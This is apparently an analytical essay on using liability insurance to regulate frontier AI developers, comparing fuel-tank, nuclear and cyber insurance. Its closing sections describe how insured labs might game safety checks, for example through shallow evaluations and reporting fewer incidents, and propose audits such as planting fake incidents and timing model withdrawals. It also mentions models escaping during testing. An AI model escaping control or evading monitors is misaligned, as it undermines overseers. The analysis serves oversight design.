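Nuclear insurance most resembles what Trout wants for frontier AI. American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. Its site ratings match the regulator's reports, which suggests that its inspectors can tell a good plant from a bad one but doesn't show that they improved any plant. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for the tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. But every US reactor also had government inspectors over the same period, and there were no uninsured reactors for comparison.

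Trout's success stories also include insurers of US police forces, which John Rappaport described in 2016, and the mutual insurers that cover large law firms. Case studies like these can document how an insurer pressed its customers to change their rules, but they can't establish how much harm the new rules prevented.

In other cases, insurance has clearly failed to reduce harm. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers who cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to limit corporate misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coach employers on how to avoid being sued. Trout regards this as the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, because the insurer's losses fall while the harm continues.

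### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI because both involve software that changes quickly, attackers who adapt, and a few suppliers whose failure could hurt thousands of customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have largely failed to reduce their customers' overall risk.

From the start, cyber insurers lacked data on every kind of incident except data breaches. US states required companies to report thefts of personal data, but companies rarely had to report ransomware, spying or attacks that knocked their systems offline, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early policies therefore covered little except data breaches.

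Insurers later built up their own claims records, but these had gaps because the insurers' lawyers feared lawsuits. According to Trout, these lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was hacked. This reduces the company's chance of losing a lawsuit, but it also makes the same attack more likely to happen again.

Pricing insurance by revenue and industry makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to lose $60,000 a year to hackers and could reduce this to $20,000 by spending $15,000 a year on two-step logins. An uninsured company would buy the logins and save $25,000 a year overall. If the company instead had a policy that paid 90% of any loss, at a premium that didn't depend on its security, the logins would reduce its own losses by only $4,000. It wouldn't buy them, although they would save its insurer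 $36,000.

Insurers can improve companies' security without pricing risk more accurately, by refusing to cover those that lack two-step logins, as many now do. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making such logins standard. Trout adds that insurers have agreed to require software that monitors each computer for signs of attack, and sees this as proof that they can identify lasting safeguards. CSIS goes further, arguing that insurers' requirements determined corporate security in practice while Congress spent decades debating cybersecurity laws.

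Insurers probably sped up the spread of two-step logins. How much is unclear, because Riedenstein and Trout don't compare insured companies with uninsured ones, and the attacks gave all companies a reason to add two-step logins. It's even less clear how many attacks the insurers' requirement prevented. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers demand basic controls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best.

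Researchers could test whether an insurer's new condition reduces break-ins. Companies renew their policies in different months, so the condition reaches some of them almost a year before others. If the companies that faced it first had fewer break-ins during that year than similar companies that faced it last, the condition probably worked. Boomhower used the timing of Texas drillers' licence renewals in much the same way.

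Trout's other hopeful sign, the continuous scanning of customers' systems, needs a similar test. Trout's footnotes cite a 2021 finding by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham that new data tools had changed how insurers advertised and priced cyber cover, but had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on their behaviour. Insurers may have improved since then, because the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 gave them a stronger reason to.

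Trout and the sceptics agree that the law should require disclosure. Trout thinks that laws on reporting data breaches pushed insurers back towards preventing harm, because they made incidents harder to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff think that twenty years ago the United States could have required companies to report other attacks too, if officials hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data themselves. AI regulators can avoid that mistake by requiring incident reports before an insurance market develops.

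### What the successes have in common

The table compares frontier AI with the three industries that offer the most useful lessons.

| Condition | Fuel tanks | Nuclear plants | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer can see the precautions | Yes | Yes, by visiting | Partly | Only with access to the developer's systems |
| Experts know which precautions work | Yes | Mostly | For some basic attacks | For basic security, but not for much else |
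| The insurer can trace harm to its customer | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| The law makes clear who pays | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| The insurer is a specialist | Not necessarily | Yes | Sometimes | It could be |
| Attackers cause much of the harm | No | No | Yes | Quite possibly |

Insurers don't seem to have to be mutuals to improve safety. Trout says that nearly all the prominent success stories involve mutuals, but the best-measured one, Michigan's tank insurance, did not depend on them, since tank owners could choose among several commercial insurers. Investors also own American Nuclear Insurers. The tank policies were far below the $100 million limit above which, according to industry insiders, insurers give a policy special attention. Tank insurers could learn most of what they needed from a form giving the tank's age and material. AI insurers need more information than such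 a form can give, so they have more need of specialist staff, and perhaps of the inside knowledge that a mutual of AI developers would have.

Even a specialist has to know what to look for. A new double-walled tank came with a 30-year warranty against corrosion, but no one can offer a similar warranty for the way a developer trains its model to be safe. Ordinary security is easier to judge, because an insurer could check who can copy the model's weights, whether staff use two-step logins and how quickly the developer can shut a model down. Early on, insurance is most likely to help in these areas.

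Deliberate misuse is a harder problem, and Trout accepts that insurers face extra hurdles when criminals cause the harm. Kidnap insurance is a partial exception. A ransom policy might tempt kidnappers to target its holder, but a few insurers dominate that market, and scholars think this has helped them limit the danger. That supports having one insurer for all frontier developers, so that a safeguard against misuse at one developer doesn't just send attackers to another insurer's customer.

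Insurers also do badly at preventing harm that appears long after its cause. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the wave of lawsuits came decades later. By then, higher premiums could not change what the companies had done, and some of them no longer existed. Published model weights could cause the same problem, though on a shorter timescale.

Legislators can do the most about liability. Clear liability rules would give insurers less reason to hire lawyers instead of safety engineers. Logue has pointed out that victims can sometimes sue an insurer that gave its customer serious safety advice, which discourages insurers from giving it. If the law made only the developer liable, its insurer could give advice without fear of being sued.

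All the measured effects concern accidents frequent enough to measure statistically. Based on them, it is reasonable to expect that a well-designed mandate would reduce security breaches and escapes during testing. For catastrophes, there is only the nuclear record, which has no comparison group, and Weil's argument that many of the same precautions prevent both small and large losses.

### Telling real safety work from paperwork

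Under a mandate, developers would probably publish more about safety whether or not they became safer. Similarly, Huang, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that pollution insurance led to more green innovation among Chinese companies but did little to raise its quality.

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes how an insured lab might cut corners, though the memo ultimately favours insurance for AI labs with little capital. An insured lab could run shallower evaluations, test only the obvious attacks and choose safeguards that are easy to display. It might release riskier models sooner and take longer to fix faults, while advertising its insurance as evidence of safety.

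An insurer can guard against this by naming each safeguard in the policy and testing it. For example, a policy could require the developer to be able to withdraw any model within an hour, which the insurer can check with an unannounced, timed test. A requirement to "have a plan" for withdrawing a dangerous model could be met with paperwork alone.

Release dates are also revealing, because delays cost money. If a developer has run safety tests on twenty models and never delayed, restricted or changed one as a result, either all twenty were safe or the tests don't affect its decisions. The insurer could ask the developer to write down, before each test, what result would stop the release. This would also make it harder for the developer to announce an unrealistic date and then present the delay as caution.

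Safety budgets are easier to manipulate, because a developer can count work that it would have done anyway to win customers, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts. The insurer should look instead at staff and computing power for preventing rare disasters. In the worked example, a careful developer spent $150 million a year more than a careless one. An insurer could easily see that difference in the accounts, but couldn't tell from them whether the careful developer had spent the money well.

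Incident counts can mislead because a developer that stops looking for incidents will report fewer. An insurer could correct for this by secretly planting fake incidents and checking how many the developer's monitoring catches. Suppose a developer reports ten real incidents in a year and catches half of the fakes. The true number of incidents is probably about 20. If it reports only eight the next year but catches just a fifth of the fakes, the true number is probably about 40, so safety has got worse even though the developer reported fewer incidents. Leak counts in Michigan were more trustworthy because leaks could be found when the tanks were eventually dug up.

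Insurers have started to set conditions for companies that use or sell AI. CSIS reports that Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. These are small policies in a market that is mostly moving towards exclusions. Riedenstein describes consultants advising businesses to keep lists of their AI systems and pay for independent bias tests in case insurers withdraw, but this is only advice and isn't aimed at frontier developers.

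In none of these examples did a frontier developer add a safeguard or delay a model because an insurer insisted. More convincing evidence would be a case in which a developer failed an insurer's inspection, fixed the fault the insurer had found and only then got its policy.
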